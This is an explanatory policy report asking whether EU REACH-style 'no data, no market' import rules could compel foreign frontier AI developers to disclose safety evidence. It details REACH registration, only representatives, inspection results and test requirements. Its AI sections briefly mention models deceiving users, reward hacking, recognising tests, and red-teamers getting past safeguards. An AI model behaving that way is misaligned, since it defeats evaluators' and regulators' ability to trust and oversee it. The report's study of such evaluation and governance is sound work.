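# Can importer-side rules force foreign AI developers to disclose safety evidence?

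## What REACH requires and what safety evidence AI developers hold

Importer-side rules are laws that require a foreign producer, or someone acting for it, to meet certain duties before its product can be sold in the importing country. Because these duties are a condition of sale, they can affect producers over whom that country has no direct authority. Under the European Union's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), a company that wants to bring a chemical into the EU in quantity must first file data on the chemical's hazards, wherever it is made. For countries that buy the most capable AI models but do not build them, a pressing question is whether a similar condition could obtain safety evidence from the developers.

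Most countries are in that position. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China. "Notable" is a wider class than the frontier, but development is clearly concentrated in those two countries. A regulator in Nairobi or Jakarta who wants to know how a model behaved in its developer's tests has to ask a company that answers to another government and may have little reason to reply. The same chapter found that the most capable models are now the least transparent.

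### From proof of danger to "no data, no market"

Before REACH, EU law required companies to test any substance new to the market since September 1981 before selling more than 10 kilograms of it. Companies had reported 100,106 substances already on sale by that date. These did not face the same testing requirements, and they made up more than 99 per cent of the volume on the market.

Authorities carried the burden of proof for these older substances. According to the European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the white paper that proposed REACH, they could demand further tests from industry only after proving that a substance might present a serious risk, which was almost impossible without test results. Any demand also had to pass through a lengthy committee procedure. The Commission was arguing for a new law and had every reason to exaggerate the old one's faults,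 but its numbers are hard to dismiss. Authorities had selected some 140 substances for comprehensive risk assessment, compared with an estimated 30,000 existing substances on sale in volumes above one tonne, and had finished only a small number of the assessments. Governments had acted on asbestos and benzene only after those substances had caused harm.

REACH shifted the burden onto companies, so officials no longer need to suspect a problem before asking for data. Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), the legal text of REACH, is headed "No data, no market". Unless an exemption applies, nobody may manufacture a substance in the EU or place it on the EU market without registering it. The duty starts at one tonne a year for each manufacturer or importer. In the recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, the European Parliament and Council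 wrote that companies should obtain the information they need to assess a substance, "if necessary by performing new tests", and should normally submit it to the authorities.

Registration shows that a company has filed the information the law requires, not that regulators have approved the substance. The companies that make, import and use the substance remain responsible for its safe use. The EU uses separate procedures to ban a chemical or limit its uses, and these can draw on the registration data.

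The regulation has large exemptions, including waste, radioactive substances and polymers (the long-chain molecules that make up plastics). These exemptions will probably last. The Commission indicated in April 2026 that it would not propose a comprehensive revision of REACH, and *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) concludes that major reforms such as polymer registration now appear to be no longer under consideration. The regulated industry is not asking for the core of the law to be removed, either. *The cornerstone of the chemicals legislation in Europe*, a position statement from Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, calls REACH fit for purpose and attributes most of the current problems to implementation and enforcement.

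### One substance, from factory to registration number

Suppose a company in India makes a solvent, and a firm in Rotterdam wants to import 40 tonnes of it a year. Because this is more than one tonne, REACH requires the Rotterdam firm to register the solvent before the first shipment arrives. The Indian company has no duty to register, but it may appoint a representative in the EU to take over the importer's duty.

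The importer first sends an inquiry to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which receives registrations. If another company has already registered the same solvent, the importer can refer to the earlier studies if it has permission to use them. If nobody has, it must assemble the data itself. It collects what is already available, compares this with the information legally required for its tonnage, and fills the gaps. ECHA's *Guidance in a Nutshell* (2017) treats new studies as a last resort. The manufacturer in India is likely to hold much of what the importer needs, such as the solvent's exact composition and impurities. The manufacturer has a reason to cooperate, because without its help the importer may be unable to complete the registration, and the manufacturer would then lose the sale.

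The result is a registration dossier that identifies the importer and the substance, lists the uses, gives the hazard classification and guidance on safe use, and summarises the studies. Because the volume exceeds ten tonnes, the importer must add a chemical safety report, which covers dangers to health, physical dangers such as flammability, and harm to the environment, including whether the substance persists and builds up in living things. If the solvent is hazardous in certain ways, the report must also estimate how much of it people and the environment will be exposed to in each use.

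The importer submits the dossier and pays a fee. ECHA then has three weeks to check that every required element is present. Under Article 20, this check does not cover the quality or adequacy of the data. If something is missing, ECHA tells the importer what to add and sets a deadline. If the importer misses the deadline, ECHA rejects the registration and keeps the fee. If the file is complete, ECHA issues a registration number and the solvent can enter the EU. The importer must then keep the dossier up to date, and must submit more data if its imports reach the next threshold, 100 tonnes.

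### The evidence that AI developers hold

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some laws identify these developers by the computing power they use for training. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, explains that California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. These models are general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Act defines as models that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into many different products.

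Developers test these models in several ways. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially if misused, such as break into a computer network or help a novice make a biological weapon. An alignment evaluation examines what the model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users or finds ways to score well on a task without doing it (reward hacking). In a safeguard test, people try to get past a model's protections, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, and record which attempts succeed. The results need careful interpretation because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

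Outsiders learn of this work mainly through system cards and safety frameworks. A system card describes the properties and risks of an AI system, and frontier companies commonly use the term for the report on their latest release, according to the glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A safety framework describes how a developer plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025.

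System cards can be detailed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed the documentation of several leading models of that year. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covered biological risk, cybersecurity, deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and reported attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 covered reward hacking and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. These are good examples, but across 100 model cards (an older name for much the same document), technical topics appeared more than 90 per cent of the time, while topics critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half.

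Developers share some safety evidence without making it public. Outside evaluators may work with a model before its release. The EU's Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the Code, adequate access for evaluators may include the model's internal activations and written reasoning, or a version with few guardrails, and the recommended time is at least twenty business days. Governments also receive some evidence. Under SB 53, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send it summaries, normally every quarter, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Competitors share some evidence with each other too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)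 found that one company's framework includes a commitment to share substantial detail about risk levels and controls, seemingly with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Developers keep the rest private. Stanford HAI found that they no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This information shows how a company built a model, but bears only indirectly on whether the model is safe. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more worrying gap. Developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research within the company, where outsiders have little oversight. The paper calls for developers to disclose those models' capabilities, how staff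 use them, what safety measures apply and who is in charge, partly in system cards and partly in private reports to regulators.

Developers withhold some safety evidence to protect commercial secrets, but they also have a legitimate security reason. An attacker could learn from a full record of a test in which a model gave useful help with a pathogen. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security. Because of this trade-off, publishing everything would be a poor goal for any rule.

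Developers send the quarterly summaries to California's state government. A government with no disclosure law of its own mostly has only what developers choose to publish or what other governments make them publish.

### Disclosure, production and publication

A rule on safety evidence can require disclosure, production or publication. Disclosure means giving an authority evidence the developer already has, production means running a test the developer would not otherwise have run, and publication means making the results available for anyone to read.

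REACH mainly requires companies to produce safety data. In 2001, these data did not exist for most chemicals, so a duty only to disclose would have yielded little. Companies submit the data they produce to ECHA in a registration dossier. ECHA may publish less than it receives, because a registrant can ask it to keep certain items off the internet if the registrant explains why their release could harm its commercial interests or someone else's.

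Frontier AI developers, by contrast, already hold a great deal of safety evidence that foreign governments have never seen. A duty of disclosure alone could therefore obtain much at little cost, since the developers have already paid for the tests. Its serious weakness is that a developer that never ran an alignment evaluation has nothing to disclose and breaks no rule, so one that expects a bad result has a reason not to test. A duty to produce evidence would prevent this, but someone would have to decide which test the developer must run, on which version of the model and with how much effort. The Code of Practice goes some way toward such a duty by asking signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators for most new frontier models.

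Publication matters most to countries without a regulator able to read a confidential file. SB 53 helps them in one respect, because it requires large developers to post their safety frameworks on their websites, where an official in Jakarta can read them. But developers may write more guardedly for the public than for a regulator bound to secrecy, and the results most relevant to a model's dangers are often unsafe to publish.

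### What would have to carry over from chemicals to AI

Leigh Dodds's blog post *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), presented as a thought experiment, took "no data no market" as a model for regulating AI. Companies would register AI systems for certain uses, such as facial recognition and self-driving vehicles, with standard documentation. They would test the systems under agreed protocols and share data and costs, as chemical companies do when several of them register one substance. Dodds noted that sharing suits uses of AI that need similar data, and that there may be few of those. General-purpose models make sharing harder still, because while two importers of the same solvent can rely on one toxicity study, a regulator can learn little about one developer's model from a test of another's.

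The post did not discuss developers abroad, and whether the parallel extends to them depends on how REACH works in practice. Somebody within the EU's legal reach has to be liable for the data. For chemicals, that can be the importer, who receives a physical cargo, but an AI model may reach its users through a server in another country, with no importer in the ordinary sense. The law also has to specify the evidence closely enough that companies and officials can tell whether the duty has been met. Someone then has to check the submissions, and three weeks and a list of required items are not enough if the data are poor. Finally, the producer has to want access to the market. The maker of the solvent may decide that 40 tonnes a year do not justify the cost of the studies, and an AI developer can likewise delay or withhold a model in a country whose requirements are too demanding.

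## How REACH binds manufacturers outside the EU, and how many comply

The Indian company in the solvent example has no duties under REACH. It cannot register its solvent because it is based outside the EU, according to *Only Representatives (ORs)*, guidance from HSA, Ireland's chemicals regulator. The EU instead regulates the companies that buy the solvent, so the threat of lost sales is the only pressure REACH puts on the manufacturer.

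### The importer's duty

Article 3 of REACH defines import as physically bringing goods into the EU's customs territory, and an importer as a person or company based in the EU that is responsible for the import. Article 6 requires the importer to register.

The company named on the customs papers is not always the importer in this sense. For example, a warehouse in Antwerp may receive solvent that a firm in Lyon ordered from India. ECHA's *Forum REACH-EN-FORCE 3* (2015) describes inspections in which officials traced such shipments along the supply chain to the company that had ordered them.

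The duty to register applies to each substance separately, including substances inside a mixture. A firm that imports 50 tonnes a year of a cleaning product containing 10% of a particular detergent imports 5 tonnes of that detergent and must register it. The rules for finished objects are lighter. Under Article 7, importers must register a substance in an object only if it exceeds one tonne a year and the object is meant to release it, as a scented eraser releases perfume.

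Unlike manufacturers in the EU, importers of mixtures may therefore be unable to name the ingredients whose data they are liable for, because the supplier keeps the formula secret.

### The only representative

Article 8 lets a manufacturer outside the EU relieve its customers of this duty by appointing a person or company inside the EU as its "only representative". Companies that make substances, blend mixtures or produce finished objects may do this, but distributors may not. The representative takes over the importers' duties under REACH. The manufacturer must tell its importers about the appointment, and the law then treats them as downstream users, companies that use a chemical in their business but do not have to register it. Appointing a representative is voluntary under REACH, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers abroad to appoint a comparable "authorised representative".

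An only representative needs enough practical experience with chemicals to do the job. It must keep up-to-date records of the quantities of chemicals imported, the customers who bought them, and the supply of the latest safety data sheet, which describes a chemical's hazards to users. If it works for several manufacturers, it must file a separate registration for each.

Chemical Industries Association's *Only Representatives*, advice from the British industry body, gives two reasons why a manufacturer would choose to appoint a representative: suppliers often have the technical expertise that registration requires, and they want to keep selling to the EU. Secrecy is another reason. A registrant has to identify the substance in its dossier, so a supplier without a representative may have to reveal its ingredients to every customer that imports them. Appointing one lets the supplier confine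 that information to a single company it chooses. The supplier also needs only one registration, however many customers it has.

Suppose the Indian company sells 40 tonnes of its solvent a year to the firm in Rotterdam, 65 tonnes to a firm in Lyon and half a tonne to a firm in Gdańsk. Without a representative, the firms in Rotterdam and Lyon must each register and pay a fee, although they would normally submit the hazard data jointly. The firm in Gdańsk does not have to register because it imports less than a tonne a year. If the company appoints an only representative in Dublin to cover all three customers, the representative adds up their imports and files a single registration for 105.5 tonnes. None of the three firms then has to register.

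The total has crossed the 100-tonne threshold, which neither importer would have reached alone. Appointing a representative can therefore increase both the evidence the EU receives and the manufacturer's costs. The arrangement covers only this manufacturer's solvent. If the firm in Lyon also buys 15 tonnes a year from a Turkish company that has no representative, the Lyon firm must register those 15 tonnes itself.

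Many manufacturers have chosen this route. In June 2015, 30 per cent of the 10,620 companies with full registrations on ECHA's records were acting as only representatives. Among companies inspected in 2014, representatives with registrations held an average of 47 each, compared with 10 for importers.

The importers are exempt only if the representative has registered the solvent, and in a large enough quantity. Otherwise the firm in Lyon is importing it illegally, even if it acted in good faith. The firm may also struggle to find out whether the solvent is properly registered. According to the interpretation of Article 8 that the Forum's working group prepared for inspectors, a manufacturer has to tell its importers that it has appointed a representative, but does not have to name the representative.

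### Monomers in imported polymers: the S.P.C.M. ruling

An importer may also have to register substances that no longer exist in their original form when the goods arrive. Polymers are exempt from registration, but Article 6(3) requires anyone who makes or imports one to register the monomers, the smaller molecules used to build it, unless a company further up the supply chain has already done so. The duty applies only if the monomer makes up at least 2 per cent of the polymer's weight in chemically bound form and totals at least one tonne a year. A firm that imports 50 tonnes a year of a polymer that is 10 per cent bound monomer by weight must therefore register 5 tonnes of that monomer. If it imported only 8 tonnes of the polymer, the monomer would come to 0.8 tonnes and the firm would not have to register it.

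Four companies challenged this rule in an English court. InforMEA's *The Queen, on the application of* (2009), a case record in a legal database, lists S.P.C.M., a French manufacturer of polymers for treating wastewater; C.H. Erbslöh, a German distributor; Lake Chemicals and Minerals, a British importer; and Hercules, an American holding company. The English court referred the case to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in July 2009.

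*Case C‑558/07, S.P.C.M. and others* (2009), a summary of the judgment, sets out the companies' arguments. They cited expert opinions that monomers lose their individual properties once they have reacted, and that polymers are generally stable and safe. They argued that it made no sense to exempt a polymer but require registration of the monomers used to make it. They also argued that the rule discriminated against importers, because a manufacturer in the EU knows the composition of its own polymer, whereas an importer depends on the goodwill of a foreign supplier for that information.

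The court rejected both arguments. It held that Article 6(3) covers precisely the monomers that have reacted and become part of the polymer. The EU legislature had wide discretion in such a technical field, and the court would overturn its choice only if the measure was manifestly inappropriate. On discrimination, the court accepted that importers were in a different position because they depended on their suppliers for information. But it found that fair competition justified treating them the same as EU manufacturers, because a lighter duty would have given importers an advantage.

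This reasoning protects companies in the EU from competitors with lower costs, but doesn't help importers get the information. Inside Energy & Environment's *EU Court of Justice Decides on Complex Articles under REACH* (2015), a legal commentary on a later case, observed that the court had shown little concern for the effect of such rulings on international trade. ECHA revised its advice to companies to match the earlier judgment, and its *Guidance for monomers and polymers* (2012) also clarified how to calculate the tonnage.

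After S.P.C.M., an importer cannot excuse itself because only its supplier knows what went into the product. It must persuade the supplier either to share the information or to appoint a representative, or buy from another supplier that will. A European company that builds its product on a foreign AI model without having seen the developer's test results could raise the same objection to a rule that made it liable for them.

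### The inspections of 2013 and 2014

The EU's member states, not ECHA, enforce the duty to register and set the penalties. Their authorities coordinate inspections through the Forum, a network that ECHA hosts. In the Forum's third joint project, REF-3, authorities in 28 countries inspected 1,169 companies and 5,746 substances during 2013 and 2014. They used customs declarations to decide which importers and representatives to visit, and 86 per cent of the inspections concerned imported substances.

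Inspectors found 151 companies, or 13 per cent of those inspected, in breach of their registration duties for at least one substance. Of these, 107 lacked a registration they needed. Only 29 companies, about 2 per cent of those inspected, were "free riders" that had registered none of the substances they had to. ECHA considered 13 per cent very high so many years after REACH had come into force, but saw no sign of systematic evasion. The breach rate was 18 per cent among companies with fewer than ten employees and 8 per cent among large ones.

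Inspectors would have found more missing registrations if the law had already applied in full. Companies had until 2018 to register many older substances. In a sample of 1,138 substances that inspectors examined more closely, 15 per cent were lawfully unregistered because the company planned to meet a later deadline.

Compliance varied widely by role. Among companies with a single role, inspectors found 7 per cent of manufacturers, 19 per cent of importers and 34 per cent of only representatives in breach. Including companies with several roles lowers the figures to 6 per cent for manufacturers and 15 per cent for importers.

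How often inspectors find breaches by representatives also depends on how closely they check. In 2014, many importers told inspectors that a representative had taken over their duty. Inspectors followed up 104 of these cases with the representative and found at least one breach in 33 (32 per cent). They had found breaches in 16 cases before checking the specific duties in Article 8 in detail.

Of the inconsistencies inspectors recorded along these supply chains, 23 per cent involved a company that was not actually the representative, 21 per cent involved a representative that did not know the importer it was supposed to cover, and 10 per cent involved a representative that did not exist. Only 5 per cent involved a representative that had failed to register the substance.

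A faulty customer list is less serious than a missing dossier for a regulator that wants hazard data, but it still matters because REACH requires more data at higher tonnages. A representative that does not know who is importing the solvent cannot add up the quantities, and may register 40 tonnes when the true figure is above 100.

In its report, ECHA attributed much of the problem to Article 8, which does not specify what importers and representatives must tell each other. ECHA asked the Commission to amend the article so that importers would be exempt from registering only if they held documents from the representative confirming the quantities covered. It also asked that representatives be required to name their importers in the registration dossier, so that ECHA could check for the names when it reviewed the dossier for completeness. Article 8 still contained neither requirement in January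 2020, more than four years after the report.

### The inspections of 2024

ECHA's *Forum REF-12 project report* (2025) covers a newer project that checked only imports. Authorities in 29 European countries carried out 2,603 checks in 2024. About half concerned restrictions, such as limits on heavy metals in jewellery. Another 1,211 concerned registration, but 408 of these involved substances that were exempt, for instance because the company imported less than a tonne a year. Of the remaining 803 substances, 146 (18 per cent) did not meet the registration requirement, nearly always because they had no registration.

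Much of the non-compliance involved mixtures. Registration was missing for 32 per cent of substances imported in mixtures, compared with 7 per cent of those imported on their own. ECHA suggests that importers of mixtures may not know the rules or may be unwilling to follow them.

The figures also suggest a lack of cooperation from suppliers. Importers had registered 37 per cent of the substances imported alone and 38 per cent of those in mixtures. The difference between the two groups came from only representatives, which had registered 56 per cent of the substances imported alone but 30 per cent of those in mixtures. Importers had not made up for the registrations that foreign suppliers of mixtures had not arranged. Secret formulas may be one reason, although the project did not test this.

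The results for representatives are also the best evidence that importer-side pressure works. Across both groups, representatives had registered 357 of the 803 substances, compared with 300 for importers. Foreign companies with no duty under REACH had therefore arranged more than half of the valid registrations in the sample.

Results differed by country of origin:

| Country of origin | Substances subject to registration | In breach | Rate |
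|---|---|---|---|
| China | 299 | 47 | 16% |
| United Kingdom | 89 | 25 | 28% |
| Türkiye | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| United States | 61 | 4 | 7% |
| India | 54 | 10 | 19% |
| Other countries | 220 | 22 | 10% |

Brexit may explain the British figure. Registrations held in the UK became invalid in the EU when the country left, and companies had to transfer them to a registrant in a member state or register again. Some evidently did neither. A company can have all the data and still lose its right to sell, because REACH requires a registrant inside the EU as well as a dossier.

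These percentages are not estimates for the whole market. Authorities in both projects chose many targets from customs data, often looking for likely offenders, which tends to raise the rate of breaches found. ECHA warns that it did not design REF-12 as a study of the market, and the number of checks ranged from 9 in Estonia to 428 in Belgium.

The results do not show that compliance worsened between 2014 and 2024. REF-3 found registrations missing for 3 per cent of substances, out of a total that includes exempt substances and some made in the EU. If REF-12 had also counted exempt substances, its rate would have been 12 per cent instead of 18. By 2024, companies could also no longer rely on the later registration deadlines. A 2020 project covering both manufacturers and importers found registrations missing for 6.5 per cent of substances.

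### What customs can see

Inspectors can look for unregistered imports because customs records physical goods at the border. In REF-3, customs gave 27 of the 28 national authorities the quantity and country of origin of imported chemicals. Twenty-two also learned who the exporter was, and 18 learned where the goods were going.

These records have serious gaps. Customs officers classify goods by product codes, which are often too broad to show what a mixture contains, and ECHA has asked the Commission for more detailed ones. An only representative is hard to trace from the declarations because it neither sends nor receives the goods. Inspectors need a full year of records to tell whether a 600-kilogram shipment is lawful, since it may take the company above one tonne for the year. Each country also keeps its own data. In 2015, ECHA recommended a single EU database because authorities could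 not easily trace all the imports that one representative covered across several countries.

If customs officers have reasonable cause to think a shipment breaks EU law, they suspend its release and notify the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not ask within four working days for the suspension to continue, customs releases the goods, provided the other customs requirements are met. If the authority finds a breach, it prohibits the sale and customs must not release the shipment.

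Authorities seldom enforce registration by stopping goods at the border. In REF-12, 80 per cent of registration checks relied on import data that inspectors had requested from customs, and these checks had no effect on customs clearance. Despite the "no data, no market" rule, a company can often import an unregistered chemical and be questioned only later, if at all.

This approach makes good use of the inspectors' expertise. They found breaches in 14 per cent of the checks based on customs data they had requested, and in the same share of the 63 checks they made jointly with customs officers. Customs officers found none in the 23 checks they made alone. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a border force cannot enforce a technical rule without specialists. Even the specialists checked only whether a registration existed and covered the right quantity, not whether the hazard data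 behind it were sound.

An AI model used over the internet produces no customs declaration, so a regulator would need another record of which models companies supply in its market, and to whom.

### Advice, orders and fines

Companies caught without a registration were rarely punished. When REF-3 inspectors found a breach, they gave advice in 69 per cent of cases and ordered the company to correct it in 23 per cent. They imposed fines in 10 per cent and filed criminal complaints in 7 per cent. (Inspectors could take more than one measure in the same case.) ECHA explained that most companies corrected the problem as soon as inspectors told them. That is a fair reason for leniency towards a small importer that had never heard of REACH, but leniency also lets a company wait until inspectors arrive and then register at little extra cost. ECHA concluded that authorities would increasingly need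 fines and criminal complaints for companies that persistently broke the rules.

Written advice and orders were again the most common measures in 2024. Authorities were much tougher on goods they checked before release, keeping 88 per cent of the non-compliant products off the market and letting in another 8 per cent only after the importer had corrected the problem. However, most of these early checks concerned restrictions, so the figures largely reflect items such as jewellery with too much nickel. An importer cannot correct that defect by filing a document, as it can with a missing registration.

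All of these measures fall on companies in the EU. The manufacturer abroad pays no fine and loses sales only if its customers have to stop importing. An only representative is liable in the importers' place, but 36 of the 108 that inspectors visited in 2014 had fewer than ten employees. A fine in proportion to a firm that small may matter little to a large chemical manufacturer abroad.

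## How REACH defines the required data and accepts tests done abroad

Whoever registers the solvent, whether the firm in Rotterdam or the representative in Dublin, can look up the required tests in Annexes VII to X of REACH. The annexes list them by property, from melting point to effects on unborn animals. Which tests apply depends mainly on how many tonnes the company makes or imports in a year, so it can work out most of what it must submit before anyone knows how hazardous the substance is.

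The dossier must also identify the substance precisely. Under Annex VI, registrants report its constituents, its impurities and their typical concentrations, and describe their analytical methods in enough detail for another chemist to repeat them. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/477* (2022) added a requirement to name any foreign manufacturer that has appointed an only representative and, where appropriate, to give the location of its factory. The Indian company therefore appears in ECHA's files even though it has no duties under the law.

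### A list that grows with tonnage

The requirements accumulate, so a registrant at 100 tonnes must also supply everything on the lists for 1 and 10 tonnes.

| Tonnes a year | Annex | Examples of what the annex adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | VII | Flash point; mutations in bacteria; short-term harm to water fleas |
| 10 or more | VIII | 28-day repeated-dose study; screening for reproductive harm; short-term harm to fish |
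| 100 or more | IX | 90-day repeated-dose study; prenatal study in one species; long-term harm to fish |
| 1,000 or more | X | Prenatal study in a second species; extended one-generation reproductive study |

The Rotterdam firm imports 40 tonnes, so it needs the data in Annexes VII and VIII. Annex VII lists fourteen physical and chemical properties, such as boiling point and flash point (the temperature at which a liquid's vapour can catch fire). It also includes tests for skin and eye irritation, mutations, poisoning by mouth and harm to aquatic life. Annex VIII relies more on live animals. In the 28-day study, for example, a laboratory repeatedly doses males and females of one species and looks for damage.

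If the Dublin representative registers all 105.5 tonnes instead, Annex IX applies too. The repeated-dose study then lasts 90 days, and a laboratory must dose pregnant rats or rabbits and examine the fetuses. If sales later passed 1,000 tonnes, the representative would have to repeat the prenatal study in the other species. It would also need a study that follows the offspring of dosed animals, unless it had already done one at the lower tonnage.

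Few new substances reach that stage. CIRS's *ECHA releases sixth REACH report on animal testing alternatives*, a consultancy's summary of a June 2026 report, counts 424 new substances that companies registered with hazard data between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 74 per cent were in the lowest band, where the law does not routinely require even the 28-day study. Some older substances in that band need only the physical and chemical data, unless they meet criteria that suggest greater danger.

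The left column of each annex lists the required information, and the right column lists the conditions under which a registrant may omit or replace it, or must provide more. Annex IX, for instance, requires a test of whether a substance builds up in fish, but the registrant can skip it if the substance has little tendency to do so. The annex gives the example of a log K<sub>ow</sub> of 3 or less, which means that when the substance spreads between water and octanol, an oily liquid that stands in for body fat, its concentration in the octanol is at most 1,000 (10³) times that in the water.

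The right-hand column can also add tests. If the bacterial test in Annex VII shows worrying mutations, the registrant must run a further test on mammalian cells. A worrying result in either test also requires the registrant to propose a suitable study in live animals. A substance sold at two tonnes a year can therefore require a test that is normally on the 100-tonne list.

Tonnage is still a crude guide to danger. A company that imports 900 kilograms a year of a highly toxic substance does not have to register it. Tonnage is useful because a company can measure it and an inspector can compare it with customs records. California's SB 53 uses computing power in much the same way and has the same weakness, since a model trained with less computing power could still be dangerous.

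### Substitutes for testing

Annex XI lets registrants meet some of the requirements without running the standard study. The most common method is read-across, in which a company uses results from a similar substance. If the Indian solvent differs from a well-studied one only by a slightly longer carbon chain, the registrant might argue that the body handles both the same way and submit the well-studied solvent's 90-day study.

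A company can also combine several sources, none of them sufficient alone, which REACH calls weight of evidence. It can predict a property from the molecule's structure with a computer model, or it can ask for a waiver because a test is technically impossible or because nobody will come into contact with the substance. (The argument from lack of contact is not available for the tests in Annex VII.)

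All of these need a written justification. Britain has run its own version of REACH, regulated by HSE, since it left the EU and lost access to the EU's registration data. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* gives an idea of what regulators expect. A registrant that relies on a computer prediction should document both the model and the prediction, so that HSE can check whether the model suits that kind of substance and reproduce the estimate.

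According to CIRS, registrants had used substitutes for experiments in 36.7 per cent of cases by July 2025, compared with 31.9 per cent for experimental studies. Read-across alone accounted for 24.4 per cent. Companies rely on substitutes most for complex hazards, including reproductive harm and cancer, but their justifications often fall short of the legal standard. The annexes specify which properties a company must report on, but leave considerable room to argue about how to do so.

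A fixed list can also discourage better methods. PETA's *Report Shows Progress on Chemical Tests* says that companies still mostly use the standard fish test, in which laboratories expose fish to a chemical for 96 hours and count the deaths, although tests on fish cells are available. It attributes this to companies' fear that regulators will reject anything newer. PETA campaigns against all animal experiments, but companies do seem to choose tests they are sure regulators will accept. For skin irritation and corrosion, the annexes put methods that use no live animals first, and these made up 89.4 per cent of the studies between 2022 and 2025.

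Whoever writes the list therefore has to keep it current, and this takes time. The Commission and ECHA agreed in June 2019 that some requirements needed clarification. The Commission made some of the changes in 2021, but the rest did not apply until October 2022. Most of the changes reworded requirements for existing tests. The European Commission's *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) has a much larger aim and will presumably take longer.

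### Permission for the longer studies

At 100 tonnes or more, a company that lacks one of the studies in Annex IX or X must send ECHA a proposal and a timetable before ordering the study from a laboratory. ECHA must examine every proposal and gives priority to substances that may cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm, according to the text of Article 40 in REACH Online's *Examination of testing proposals*.

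The dossier can therefore contain a plan instead of a result, and the company can register and sell while it waits. This makes "no data, no market" weaker than it sounds for some of the most informative tests in the law.

The delay exists because of the number of animals involved. *REACH out-numbered! The future of REACH and animal numbers* (2023) reports an estimate that companies had used about 2.9 million animals by December 2022 for repeated-dose, reproductive and developmental studies under REACH alone. Tests then in preparation would need about 1.3 million more. If companies had to produce every study before applying, some would order tests that a regulator considered unnecessary or that another company had already done.

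HSE handled one new testing proposal in 2025. It first asked the public whether anyone already had the data, and received no replies. It then approved the registrant's plan, which combined two tests for genetic damage into one and so used fewer animals. HSE can also change or refuse a proposal, and the company may not start testing until it has the decision.

Another case from the same HSE report shows how much regulators still rely on judgement even with a detailed list of required data. A company sent the same proposal for a tin compound to HSE and ECHA, which were applying nearly identical laws. HSE asked for a mutation test on mammalian cells, while ECHA asked for a test for DNA damage in live animals. The company ran ECHA's test and sent the results to both regulators, and HSE accepted them because they resolved the underlying question.

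### Why a test done in India counts in Helsinki

The Indian manufacturer will probably find it easiest to use a laboratory near home. ECHA, in Helsinki, has never visited that laboratory and has no power to inspect it, but it can use the results if the laboratory followed a recognised method and kept proper records.

For many of the tests in the annexes, the recognised method is a numbered test guideline from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Guideline 414, for example, is the protocol for the prenatal study, and 443 is for the extended one-generation study. Because the annexes cite these numbers, a company in India can give a laboratory the same instructions as a company in Germany.

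Tests of toxicity to people and wildlife must also comply with Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules for planning, carrying out, recording and archiving studies. GLP lets an inspector reconstruct from the records what the laboratory did, which makes fraud and carelessness harder to hide. It does not make a badly chosen test informative. Each country runs its own programme to monitor its laboratories.

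Under the OECD's system of Mutual Acceptance of Data, if a laboratory in one participating country follows the OECD's test guidelines and GLP, all the other participating countries must accept its data. Countries outside the OECD can join as provisional members, and they become full members once their national programme for monitoring laboratories passes an OECD evaluation. ECHA can rely on Indian inspectors because the OECD has evaluated India's monitoring programme.

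APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals* lists seven non-OECD countries as full participants as of 2020: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. The United States takes part as an OECD member. China, which supplied more of the substances in the 2024 registration checks than any other country, was not on the list. A Chinese manufacturer could not rely on this agreement to get a Chinese laboratory's test accepted, and might have to pay for a test elsewhere.

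Participating countries agree not to make a company repeat a sound study because it was done abroad, but they can still require different tests and draw different conclusions from the results. OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) estimates that the organisation's work on chemicals saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year, up from a net figure of about €177 million based on data from 2006 to 2008. The OECD was valuing its own programme, and the total covers more than mutual acceptance. Still, a company that sells one pesticide or solvent in thirty countries could save money by not repeating the same studies for each.

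The agreement also makes an importer-side rule easier to impose. A manufacturer is less likely to leave a market over the cost of a study if the same study will satisfy regulators in its other markets.

### Sharing studies and costs

Companies that register the same substance normally submit its hazard data together. One of them, the lead registrant, files the shared studies for the group, and each member adds its own details, such as its identity and tonnage. A member may submit some data separately, for instance to protect a commercial secret. ECHA's *The use of alternatives to testing on animals for the REACH Regulation* found in 2017 that companies had registered 98 per cent of substances jointly.

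A company that registers later buys a letter of access, which lets it refer to the group's studies. According to the consultancy EcoMundo, the price depends on how many studies there are and how many companies share them. Suppose four registrants have spent €100,000 each on studies, and a fifth needs the same data. If they divide the €400,000 equally, the newcomer pays €80,000 and each of the others gets €20,000 back. The newcomer pays only for data it has to submit, so an importer of 40 tonnes does not have to contribute to a 90-day study.

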